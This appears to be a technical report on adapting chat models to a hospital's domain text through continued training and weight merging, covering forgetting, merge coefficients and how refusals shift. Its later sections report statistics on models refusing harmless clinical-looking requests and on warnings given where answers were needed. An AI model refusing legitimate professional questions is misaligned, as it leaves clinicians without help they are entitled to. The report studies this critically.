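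A plain average of two vectors of equal length is shorter than either, because it cuts across the arc between them. Its length is $\cos(\theta/2)$ times the original. At 90 degrees that is a loss of 29%, which could seriously weaken a network's signals. At two degrees, roughly the angle between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B going by Wu and colleagues' measurements, the loss is less than 0.02%. When $\theta$ is small, $\sin\theta$ almost equals $\theta$, and the two coefficients in spherical interpolation approach $1-a$ and $a$. A chat model and its domain-trained copy should be close enough that the choice of method makes very little difference.

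With three or more models, the order of merging can matter. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate assistant merged from several specialists. The best result came from merging the two specialists trained on checkable tasks first, then adding the general one. The paper attributes this to SLERP, which gives different weights depending on the order. But merging three models in sequence, with equal shares at each step, also makes the last model half of the total and the first two a quarter each, even when each step is a plain average.

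### BioMistral: three billion tokens of medical papers

In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) carried out almost exactly the hospital's plan on an older model. They trained all the weights of Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model, on three billion tokens of open-access medical papers. They then merged the result half and half with the original by three methods, including DARE and TIES. DARE sets a random selection of the weight changes from training to zero and enlarges the rest. TIES keeps only part of each set of changes and resolves conflicts in sign. They also averaged the two models' predictions without merging weights.

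The table shows accuracy on ten medical question sets, with three worked examples in each prompt. PubMedQA has its own column because it distorts the average. The last column gives the average over all ten sets after further fine-tuning on medical questions.

| Model | PubMedQA | Other nine sets | All ten | All ten, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 72.2 | 48.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
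| After medical training | 37.6 | 51.7 | 50.3 | 57.3 |
| Merged by SLERP | 68.1 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| Merged by DARE | 70.0 | 52.9 | 54.6 | 59.4 |
| Merged by TIES | 44.3 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 57.9 |
| Averaged predictions | 68.0 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 58.7 |

Domain training alone lowered the overall average because the PubMedQA score almost halved. The SLERP merge recovered most of that loss and beat both parents on the other nine sets. TIES recovered little, possibly because it had only one update to combine and left much of it at full strength.

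The medical model could still answer PubMedQA questions. Fine-tuning raised its score to 77.5, and even rounding the weights to four bits by one method raised it from 37.6 to 61.7. Because rounding partly reversed the loss, the cause was probably a bias towards certain answers, as Labrak and colleagues also suspect. Merging is well suited to correcting such a bias, and its advantage shrank once every model had been fine-tuned.

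Labrak and colleagues say that SLERP prevents the loss of information that direct averaging often causes. But they didn't test direct averaging, so their results can't show whether SLERP works any better. They also restricted the models' output to answer letters, so their scores don't measure conversational ability.

They warn that merging tends to make a model's confidence less reliable, which matters when a doctor has to decide whether to trust a reply. In tests in seven languages other than English, the SLERP model's calibration error was higher than the medical model's in six but lower than the original chat model's in all seven.

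*Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) adds evidence from tasks closer to hospital work. A clinical model merged by SLERP learned to summarise radiology reports from fewer examples than the unmerged model. It scored 0.517 on a combined measure of text overlap with 64 examples, while the unmerged model needed 256 to score 0.516. On listing a patient's active problems, 64 examples helped the merged model as much as 512 helped the unmerged one. The hospital could use a similarly small set of examples to teach a merged model its own report formats.

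Materials scientists have also reported merges that outperform both parents. *Fine-tuning large language models for domain adaptation* (2024) compares continued pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training on models of seven and eight billion parameters, then merges the results. The abstract describes abilities that neither parent had, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model did not show this effect. To make one of the models, *Bioinspired-Base-Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B*, the researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 8,000 papers, then used SLERP to merge it with Hermes 3, another team's chat model with the same base. Hermes 3 added chat training that the adapted model never had, so the merged model's new abilities are less surprising.

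### Thomson: stronger training, then a cautious merge

Thomson is a much larger test of the chat-first order. Its evidence comes from the company that built the model, and outsiders cannot repeat the work exactly because the documents are private. Before the domain training, the team edited Qwen3.5-397B to change its values and called the edited model Snowdon. They then trained Snowdon on the domain and merged the result with the original Snowdon.

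DatologyAI, a data company, selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion. They came in three roughly equal parts:

- selected proprietary documents, such as case law, contracts, regulatory filings and decades of news
- synthetic text, which a language model wrote by rephrasing those documents in many formats
- general replay data, including web text, mathematics, code and a small amount of instruction data

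DatologyAI removed any document that shared a sequence of 13 tokens or words with a test. It developed the recipe on two public 8B models, using public text in place of the private archive. The quality of the replay data mattered a good deal in these trials, where replacing a public replay collection with the company's own raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 points and PubMedQA by 7.2.

The team compared learning rates in short pilot runs, keeping everything else fixed. High rates made training unstable and low rates made it too slow, so the team chose the rate with the lowest stable training loss. DatologyAI found that the rate with the lowest training loss also gave the best model after merging. That would spare the hospital from merging and testing a model for every candidate rate.

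Each weight update used about 4.2 million tokens, so the full run took about 48,000 updates. The learning rate fell with the square root of the number of updates, then dropped linearly over the last fifth of the run. This schedule let the team extend the main part of the run without planning its length in advance.

Chen and colleagues first tried to limit forgetting with LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each protected general ability but weakened domain learning by a similar amount. After the same later training, none of these models beat one that had skipped the domain training, either in the domain or in general ability.

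The next experiments varied the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the amount of text from 20 to 200 billion tokens. Each adapted model was merged with the earlier checkpoint, with its share ranging from 10% to 100% (no merge), and every version then received the same amount of further training. The best models came from strong domain training followed by a merge that kept only a small share of the adapted model. They beat the models with lighter domain training on both domain and general tests. With an appropriate merge, a strongly trained model also beat the model without domain training on both.

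A short run and a merge both make the update smaller, but in different ways. Chen and colleagues measure the strength of training as the learning rate times the number of tokens. In the quadratic formula, the fraction of the distance a weight has moved towards its best value for domain text is $1-(1-\eta h)^k$, which depends on almost the same product. Weights move first along directions with high curvature. Suppose $\eta h$ is 0.1 for the habits of clinical writing and 0.005 for facts that the archive rarely mentions. The table shows how far each has moved.

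| Training | Writing habits | Rare facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 steps | 88% | 10% |
| 300 steps | 100% | 78% |
| 300 steps, merged at $a = 0.3$ | 30% | 23% |

In this invented example, the merged model has picked up more than twice as much of the rare knowledge as the short run but only a third of the writing habits. If those habits cause most of the damage to conversation, the long run is the better choice. The news experiment is consistent with this explanation, since almost half the fall in IFEval came in the first tenth of the data. Thomson's results don't test the explanation directly.

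The hospital may struggle to train that strongly. One pass over its archive at Thomson's highest learning rate would have a strength of 60,000, and four passes would reach 240,000. Thomson's experiments ranged from 40,000 to 4 million. But strengths aren't fully comparable between models. BioMistral's run had a strength of about 90,000, which was enough to halve its PubMedQA score.

After merging, the team used two rounds of preference training and two of reinforcement learning. It skipped a separate instruction-tuning stage, which had caused rapid forgetting in its trials. The first preference round included mathematics, science and safety examples to repair losses that merging had not fixed. The table compares general scores at three points.

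| General tests | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Finished Thomson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Reasoning | 66.6 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but factuality also ended 2.5 points below the original. Snowdon already had most of the coding loss and all of the factuality loss, so the domain training, merge and later stages together did little general harm. The scores can't show how much the merge alone restored.

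The 21.6-point jump on long documents is suspicious. A light edit to a model's weights shouldn't raise its score that much, and the same kind of edit left the small version's score unchanged at 73.8. The original model's score of 53.0 probably reflects a problem with the test setup.

The final training run cost less than $450,000 in GPU time, but the company estimates that total development cost about $40 million, including staff and experiments. The hospital can copy the merge much more easily than the experiments that led to it.

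### Choosing the merge coefficient

A merge takes only minutes, so it is easy to try many values of $a$, but the best test score among them will be too high because part of the winner's lead is luck. If ten equally good models had independent scores with a standard error of two points, the best would look about three points better than it was. Neighbouring merges make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but still large enough to make a narrow win meaningless. Liashkov and colleagues tried shares of Gemma from 5% to 90% on the same Tajik benchmarks they use to assess Soro, so their results have some of this bias.

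Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing $a$ without looking at whether any answer is right. They trained four reasoning models on requests and answers that contained no reasoning, which often made the models stop reasoning. Then they used a separate calibration set, with 750 examples for coding in the Rust language and 400 for summarising text:

1. Merge the tuned model with the original at several values of $a$.
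2. Give each merged model the calibration requests and record how often it begins to reason.
3. Keep the largest $a$ at which it reasons every time.

This check needs only the first few tokens of each reply. The share of replies with reasoning also fell steadily as $a$ increased, so a binary search could find the limit in a few steps. The next table shows the results for Rust. The general score averages mathematics, science and instruction-following.

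| Model | Rust, original | Rust, tuned | Rust, merged | General, original | General, tuned | General, merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenThinker 7B | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 32.9 | 46.0 |
| Qwen R1-D 7B | 30.6 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 46.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Apriel 15B | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 |

The rule worked especially well for OpenThinker, which had stopped reasoning completely after tuning. Olmo 3 never stopped, so the rule left its tuned version unmerged. For Qwen R1-D, following the rule lowered the Rust score by 8.5 points and recovered only 2.2 elsewhere, which many teams would consider a poor trade. A slightly lower requirement might have worked better for that model. These models learned from short answers, not raw documents, so the best values of $a$ may be quite different for the hospital.

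The hospital could apply the same idea to ordinary chat behaviour. It would write a few hundred general requests with conditions a program can check, such as a word limit, and decide in advance how far the merged model's score may fall below the original's. It would then choose the largest $a$ that passes and run IFEval and the clinical test only once, on that model. A second calibration set of clinical questions would show whether the merged model had kept enough medical knowledge to be worth using.

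Thomson's team also used largely different sets of benchmarks for development and final testing. During training, it monitored about 10 to 15% of the examples in each development benchmark. IFEval and another instruction-following test appear in both sets, so the finished model's instruction-following score of 91.4 is less independent of development than most of its other scores.

The type of question also matters. DatologyAI found that ranking fixed answer options gave the least noisy scores, especially for models that had become worse at following instructions. But these scores barely reflect lost chat behaviour, so if the hospital chose $a$ on them alone, it could easily keep too much of the domain update.

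## Refusals and other safety behaviour under each order

A merged model can pass both IFEval and a clinical exam and still help with requests that the original chat model would refuse. Neither test contains requests that a model should refuse, so the hospital has to measure safety behaviour separately.

### Three behaviours that can change separately

Domain training can weaken any of these:

- Refusal of harmful requests: the assistant declines to help someone poison a relative.
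- Calibrated refusal: the assistant still answers legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones. A doctor treating an overdose needs to know how much paracetamol damages the liver.
- Domain duties: the assistant takes the care that the profession expects. If the right dose depends on the patient's weight, it asks for the weight first.

An assistant that refused every question about overdoses would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful requests, but it would be useless in an emergency department, while one that answered everything would help poisoners as much as doctors.

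IFEval can't detect any of this, since a model that obeyed every request would score well on it. IFEval and safety scores moved in opposite directions during the development of the legal model Thomson. Chen and colleagues measured IFEval scores of 91.4 for the original Qwen3.5-397B and 92.4 for Snowdon, the version with edited values, while the score on their adversarial safety test fell from 95.9 to 78.8. The finished Thomson model then scored 2.5 points lower than Snowdon on IFEval and 14.6 points higher on the safety test.

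### Unsafe replies in the Chinese experiments

Huang and colleagues, who added Meta's chat delta to Llama 2 models trained on Chinese, also compared how safe the models were under each order. They gave the models 200 Chinese prompts from each of seven categories, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the replies were unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies in three categories and the average over all seven.

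| Model | Training | Insults | Crime | Physical harm | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their own | Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 66.0 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 21.4 |
| Their own | Chat, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 13.0 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Their own | Base, Chinese text, delta | 13.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Their own | Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning, delta | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
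| Chinese-LLaMA | Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Base, Chinese text, delta | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Base, Chinese text, half delta | 47.5 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 16.2 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning, half delta | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Base-first models with instruction tuning had both the worst average in the table, 21.4%, and a good one, 1.7%. Two teams trained these models on different data, so a base-first model's safety evidently depends on much more than the order. A hospital that used instruction data with few refusals could easily get the worse result.

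The model that started from Meta's chat version gave unsafe replies to 7.9% of prompts, even after training on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese and a round of instruction tuning, so some of Meta's safety training probably survived. Adding the delta to the adapted base model gave 6.1%, but with 1,400 prompts in total, the difference could be due to chance. On physical harm, the category closest to medicine, the delta model was the least safe of the team's own four, with 11 unsafe replies out of 200, compared with three for the instruction-tuned model without the delta.

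In Chinese-LLaMA, halving the delta raised the unsafe rate from 0.7% to 16.2% when the model had no instruction tuning. The weaker delta explains only part of this increase, because halving it also switched most of the replies from English to Chinese, and Meta had done most of its alignment training in English. The full-delta model's unsafe rate may therefore be higher than 0.7% when it replies in Chinese.

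With the delta at half strength after instruction tuning, only 0.4% of replies were unsafe, and those were all in Chinese. A weaker delta therefore seems safe enough when other training has also taught the model to refuse. RE-Adapt worked well on news questions at half strength, but the hospital should test refusals before using that setting on a model with no other safety training.

Huang and colleagues also measured the toxicity of the models' continuations of web text that had been translated into Chinese. The chat model trained on raw Chinese with no instruction tuning afterwards, which is the hospital's cheapest option, had an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adapted base model scored 0.16 without the delta and 0.07 with it. In Li and Lee's similar experiment, toxicity in English hardly changed. Toxicity tests measure offensive language, though, so they can miss polite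 replies that give dangerous help.

### Safety tuning before or after another task

If later training damages earlier training, safety tuning should come last. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* by fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B base model on a safety task and a set of science or commonsense questions, in both orders. Each task had about the same number of examples, usually around 2,250.

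Their experiment concerns fine-tuning, not continued pretraining on billions of tokens. They also avoided chat models because refusals could have interfered with the measurements. The table shows how many points each task lost when it came first, averaged over three sets of science and commonsense questions.

| Safety task | Loss on the safety task | Loss on the question task |
| --- | --- | --- |
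| Judging whether a statement is toxic | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| Questions that invite social bias | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Graceful replies after an unsafe remark | 2.8 | −0.2 |

The safety task suffered more in all nine pairings. Ung and colleagues explain this with the curvature argument that also applies to adding a domain update. If the second task changes the weights by $\Delta$, the damage is at most about

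$$\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest curvature of the safety loss in any direction. The toxicity and bias tasks had much sharper curvature than the question tasks, so the same weight change could do more harm. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, but with only six tasks this is weak evidence for a general rule.

The format of the questions may also explain part of the loss. About half the bias questions give too little information, so the correct choice is "can't answer", whereas the science questions always have an answer. After training on the science questions, the model scored 54.6% on the bias test, roughly what it would score if it handled the clear questions well and guessed at the unclear ones. Similarly, a hospital that trains its assistant on thousands of exam questions that always have an answer could make it less willing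 to say that a patient's notes don't contain enough information.

Forgetting also varied by demographic group. In the toxicity task, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims after each of the three question tasks. The largest gap between the worst-affected group and the average was ten points. An overall safety score would not show these differences, so the hospital should also compare results across patient groups.

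Retraining on 5% of the original safety examples, roughly 110 in most cases, nearly restored the safety score with little loss of performance on the other task. A model trained on the hospital's whole archive might need far more examples, and the same caveat applies to Zheng and colleagues' ten-example repair of refusals.

### Restoring refusals with the chat delta

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar et al., 2024) provides the evidence closest to the hospital's case. Its method, MergeAlign, is the same full-strength addition as in Chat Vector. Thakkar et al. applied it to medical and financial models that another team had trained from the Llama 3 8B base on domain text with added questions and answers.

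The table gives each model's average score on five medical or five financial tasks, and the percentage of safe replies to 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. SLERP is the spherical merge with Meta's chat model.

| Model | Medical tasks | Safe replies, medical model | Financial tasks | Safe replies, financial model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B base | 51.6 | 22.6 | 68.9 | 22.6 |
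| Meta's chat model | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| Domain model | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| Domain model, preference training | 59.8 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 49.6 |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |

Adding the delta made the medical model almost as safe as Meta's chat model and barely changed its medical average. The financial average was similarly stable, but scores on individual tasks changed a good deal. The score for questions about financial reports fell from 74.4 to 67.6, while the score for classifying sentiment in financial text rose from 65.6 to 74.3.

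Preference training did much worse, but it used only LoRA and 7,000 examples. Training all the weights of the medical model raised safe replies on another test from 81.5% to 89.6%, still well below MergeAlign's 99.7%. A developer's full alignment training is hard to match with a small public dataset.

The SLERP model gave unsafe replies more often than MergeAlign. Thakkar and colleagues suspect interference between the models, but a simpler explanation is that a merge keeps only part of the chat delta. Their best SLERP merge gave the domain model all the weight in the middle layers, which would remove the delta there. They also found that MergeAlign performed worse when the strength of either component was below 1.

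The method made a Qwen coding model safer with little loss of coding ability, but it lowered both the safety and the mathematics scores of a Qwen mathematics model. The team suggests that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes, but that alone wouldn't explain the loss of safety. The hospital therefore can't assume that adding the delta will restore refusals just because the two models share a base.

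Thakkar and colleagues did not measure refusals of legitimate questions. When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the domain model gave instructions, while the MergeAlign model warned that this was dangerous. The warning scores higher on the safety test, but it would be a fault for an assistant to respond to a doctor's question about a toxic dose with a warning about overdoses.

### Protecting refusals during training

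A hospital without the base model can't add the chat delta, but it can try to protect the chat model's refusals while training it on the archive. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to do this. They first taught Llama 2 7B to refuse, using 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that looked similar, then trained it with LoRA on grade-school mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python code.

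None of this task data was harmful, but ordinary fine-tuning still damaged the refusals. The model gave unsafe replies to 66.0% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, 46.4% after the code training and 6.2% after the sentiment training. The team tried methods from continual learning, the study of how models learn new tasks without losing old ones:

- Dark experience replay (DER) mixes a few safety examples into the training and keeps the model's token scores on them close to the original model's.
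- A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them only to correct updates that would make the model less safe.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no safety examples. It keeps the model's internal representation of the new training data close to the original model's.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the safety training.
- MagMax merges the models from before and after the task training. For each weight, it keeps the value that lies further from the base model's.

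DER adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the new task:

$$L_{\text{DER}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) - z \rVert^2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the current model's list of token scores on a stored safety example, $z$ is the original model's list, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Matching the scores preserves both the wording of a refusal and information about which other replies were likely under the original model.

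A-GEM compares the gradient $g$ of the new task with the gradient $s$ of the safety examples. If their dot product is negative, the planned update would raise the safety loss, so the method replaces $g$ with

$$g - \frac{g^\top s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s.$$

For example, if $g = (3, -1)$ and $s = (0, 2)$, the corrected gradient is $(3, 0)$. The update still improves the new task in the first direction but no longer harms safety in the second.

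| Method | Unsafe replies after mathematics | Unsafe replies after code | Mathematics score | Coding score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 22.6 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 9.3% | 22.8 | 14.6 |

DER and A-GEM preserved nearly all the refusals, but mathematics scores were about two or three points lower. Both need safety examples, which the hospital could make by recording the original chat model's replies to a public set of harmful requests.

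The number of examples the hospital would need is less clear. In these experiments, the stored safety examples were 5% of the task data, or 250 to 500 examples. For the hospital, 5% would be 150 million tokens, about half a million examples of 300 tokens each. A much smaller set might work if the training repeated it, but Alssum and colleagues tested only short fine-tuning runs on three narrow tasks.

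### The cost of refusing too much

Alssum and colleagues also measured how often their models refused harmless requests that looked harmful, using a harder version of the experiment in which a tenth of the training examples were harmful.

| Method | Unsafe replies after mathematics | Harmless requests refused after mathematics | Unsafe replies after code | Harmless requests refused after code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
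| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 1.3% | 86.9% | 0.9% |
| DER | 2.3% | 14.4% | 1.7% | 16.1% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

DER protected against unsafe answers but caused many unnecessary refusals. Its stored examples all paired harmful requests with refusals, so replaying them may have taught the model to refuse more generally. The hospital could add legitimate clinical questions that resemble harmful ones, along with good answers. LwF struck a better balance between safety and unnecessary refusals, but its unsafe rate jumped to 55.6% when a fifth of the training data was harmful, so it isn't a safe default. It could also limit what the model learns from the archive, because it restricts how the model represents that text.

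Over-refusal matters more for a specialist assistant than for a general one, because professionals routinely ask questions that sound dangerous. Pharmacists ask about fatal drug interactions, criminal lawyers about violent crimes and security analysts about malware. Suppose the hospital's staff ask 500 legitimate questions about overdoses and poisons in a year, and someone makes five harmful requests. At the rates measured after the mathematics training, an assistant trained with ordinary fine-tuning would give about four unsafe replies and refuse six or seven legitimate questions. Using DER would prevent nearly all the unsafe replies, but the assistant would refuse 72 legitimate questions. With LwF, it would refuse 15.

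The hospital therefore needs two test sets, one of harmful requests and one of clinical questions that only sound harmful. It should also test the original chat model on both, because that model may already refuse too much. Small sets can't rule out rare failures. If an assistant refuses all 200 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

### Thomson: changing values and then repairing refusals

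Chen and colleagues made the Snowdon model to follow the Public AI Constitution, an openly developed set of principles, on contested political and historical topics.

They first edited Qwen's weights without further training. They compared the model's internal activity on prompts that triggered the unwanted behaviour with its activity on neutral prompts, then weakened the pattern that distinguished the two. They targeted parts of the network where the change would affect other behaviour less.

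Preference training followed. Experts corrected some answers to fit the constitution, and three open models rewrote others. The table shows safety scores before and after this realignment and at the end of Thomson's training.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Finished Thomson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
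| Average | 71.4 | 68.7 | 83.6 |

Thomson's average is 12 points higher than that of Qwen, the original model, but the whole gain comes from political neutrality. Its other two scores are slightly lower than Qwen's. The 2.5-point loss on the adversarial test is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test contains 11,167 prompts covering misleading, private and unsafe requests.

Snowdon's much larger loss shows that an intended change in values can affect other safety behaviour. One possible cause is the preference data. A judge model had discarded rewritten answers that refused or avoided the question, so training on the remaining examples may have made the model more willing to answer in general. The smaller version of Snowdon lost only 1.5 points on the same test, so the procedure doesn't always cause such a large loss.

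In the team's development tests, refusals of unsafe requests had fallen by only 0.8 points. Those tests used different prompts and ran with reasoning switched off. A hospital that relied on one short refusal test could miss a similar problem.

Most of the loss had disappeared by the end of training. The safety examples in the later preference training probably helped, but the published scores don't isolate their effect. Thomson shows that a team can start from a chat model, damage its safety behaviour and recover most of it later. This fits Ung and colleagues' finding that safety training survives better when it comes last.

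### Checking professional care

Some of Thomson's legal tests cover domain duties. One checks whether the model notices that a question lacks necessary facts, such as the jurisdiction, before it answers. Others measure factuality, meaning whether cited sources support the claims in a research report. On legal reports, factuality was 0.85 for Qwen (the original model), 0.71 for Snowdon and 0.83 for Thomson (the finished model). Completeness, meaning how much of the necessary material a report covers, rose from 0.82 for Qwen to 0.87 for Thomson.

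A clinical version could use pairs of cases that differ in one important detail. For example, one question about a paracetamol dose would give the patient's weight and the other would leave it out. The assistant should answer the first and ask for the weight in the second. Clinicians would have to write these cases and judge the replies, because a test of harmful requests would count a confident answer to either question as safe.

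## Whether domain training improves the finished assistant

The hospital can download the unadapted chat model for free. If that model answers clinical questions as well as the hospital's own assistant, the domain training was wasted, even if the assistant converses well and refuses the right requests. Developers of specialist models usually report an improvement over the unadapted model, but the improvement can be much smaller in a fair comparison.

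### What a fair comparison needs

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they came from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to ten models and added tasks that use real clinical notes.

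Using the same prompt for both models can favor one of them, because the prompt that suits one model rarely suits another. The researchers therefore tried up to 110 combinations of question format and worked examples for each model, and kept the one that scored best on separate validation questions. The best formats could differ in details as small as the punctuation after the word "Question". When both models used the prompt chosen for a medical model called Clinical-Camel-70B, Clinical-Camel beat its parent on six of eleven question sets and lost on none. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel won on none and lost on four. The hospital should likewise put as much effort into the original chat model's system prompt as into its own assistant's.

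Test scores can also depend on answer format as well as knowledge, so Jeong and colleagues scored each model twice, once when it wrote freely and once when its output was restricted to the answer letters. On medical knowledge questions without worked examples, the medical models did significantly worse than the models they were trained from in 34.8% of comparisons when they wrote freely, but in only 14.6% when restricted to letters, so many of the losses were probably due to format. The hospital needs both scores, because medical knowledge doesn't help a doctor if it is missing from the assistant's written answers.

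Small test sets make chance differences look like progress. If exactly one of two models answers correctly on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

With 500 questions and $d = 0.2$, that is two points, so a three-point lead could easily be luck. Jeong and colleagues resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win only when the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The seven medical models in the first study appeared to beat their parent models in 70.5% of comparisons that used no worked examples when this check was omitted and prompts were chosen only for the medical models. The figure fell to 9.4% when the check was applied and prompts were chosen for the parent models too.

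Both models should also have the same later training. If the hospital tunes its adapted model on 10,000 clinical conversations, it should tune the original chat model on the same conversations, or it can't tell whether the archive made a difference. The comparison between Llama-3-Physician and Meta's chat model lacked this control, since only the medical model was trained on medical exam questions. Thomson's developers included it and found that domain training helped only when it was strong and a suitable merge followed.

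### Ten medical models and their parents

The table shows the percentage of pairings of a model with a question set in which the medical model did significantly better or worse than its parent in the extended comparison. For the last two rows, the researchers fine-tuned both models on the training questions for each set.

| Test | Medical model better | No significant difference | Medical model worse |
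| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical knowledge, three worked examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge, both models fine-tuned | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, both models fine-tuned | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

Medical training helped the models slightly on knowledge questions. After equal fine-tuning, none of the medical models did significantly worse than its parent, and just over half the comparisons favoured the medical model. The average gain was 1.6 points, and it tended to be less consistent for models built on the newer Llama 3.

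The results on clinical notes matter more to the hospital. These tasks included interpreting abbreviations and deciding whether a patient had diabetes. After fine-tuning, the medical model did significantly better in five of 75 comparisons and significantly worse in two. Chance alone would produce about four significant differences in total.

BioMistral was the only medical model that won more often than it lost against its parent on knowledge questions both with and without worked examples. With examples chosen for it, BioMistral was not significantly worse than its parent on any of the 13 knowledge sets, which supports Labrak and colleagues' suspicion that its sharp drop on PubMedQA came from a bias towards certain answers. But it did worse than its parent on two of the three clinical-note tasks with worked examples.

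These results are a good reason to doubt published gains, but they don't settle the hospital's question. Only five of the ten models started from chat models. Jeong and colleagues compared the other five with the base models they started from, not with the developers' chat versions. None of the tests involved an open-ended conversation. A small real gain can also fail to reach statistical significance, especially on a short test.

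The training text also differed from the hospital's archive. Most of the models were trained on published medical papers, which are often already in general models' training data. The hospital's private protocols should be new to any general model, so training on them could add more, as it did with Thinking Machines Lab's internal documents. Training could clearly improve answers about local procedures without improving licensing exam scores, so the hospital should write some test questions from documents it keeps out of the training set and others about local facts that the training set contains.

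### German medical text at 7 and 24 billion parameters

In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on somewhat stronger chat models. They used a classifier to select 7.3 million medical documents from a German web collection and trained three chat models on them for two passes, or about 19 to 25 billion tokens. They then merged each trained model with its original using SLERP. The table shows average accuracy on three medical subjects from the German version of MMLU and a translated US licensing exam.

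| Chat model | Original | After training | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The two smaller models gained more than six points, much more than Jeong and colleagues' results would suggest, but the training text was German as well as medical. To separate the two effects, Doll and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the same amount of random German web text, less than 1% of which was medical. After merging, this copy scored 62.9, so ordinary German text produced 3.9 of the 6.2 points that the merged medical model gained. The remaining 2.3 points are about one standard error if the two scores are independent, and the model trained on random text did slightly better on the licensing exam.

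The hospital could easily copy this control by training a second model on general text in the same language and counting only the difference between the two models as the benefit of its archive. This would be more informative than comparing with the original model alone. If the hospital's chat model already handles the language well, the total gain may be much smaller than in these German experiments.

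Doll and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the models' written answers to translated medical questions. The merged Qwen model won 66% of its comparisons with the original. Against the unadapted 24B Mistral model, Qwen's win rate rose from 9% to 31%, and the gap in exam scores fell from 12.9 points to 6.7. Part of the remaining gap may come from differences between the Qwen and Mistral families rather than from size. Even so, a hospital whose hardware can run the 24B model would do better to use it unadapted than to train the 7B one.

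Adapting the 24B model itself is harder to justify. Its exam average rose by three points, but the judge preferred the original model's written answers. The adapted model's score on German grade-school mathematics also fell from 65.0 to 56.9. Doll and colleagues suspect that part of the cause may be their merge settings, which they had not tuned for larger models.

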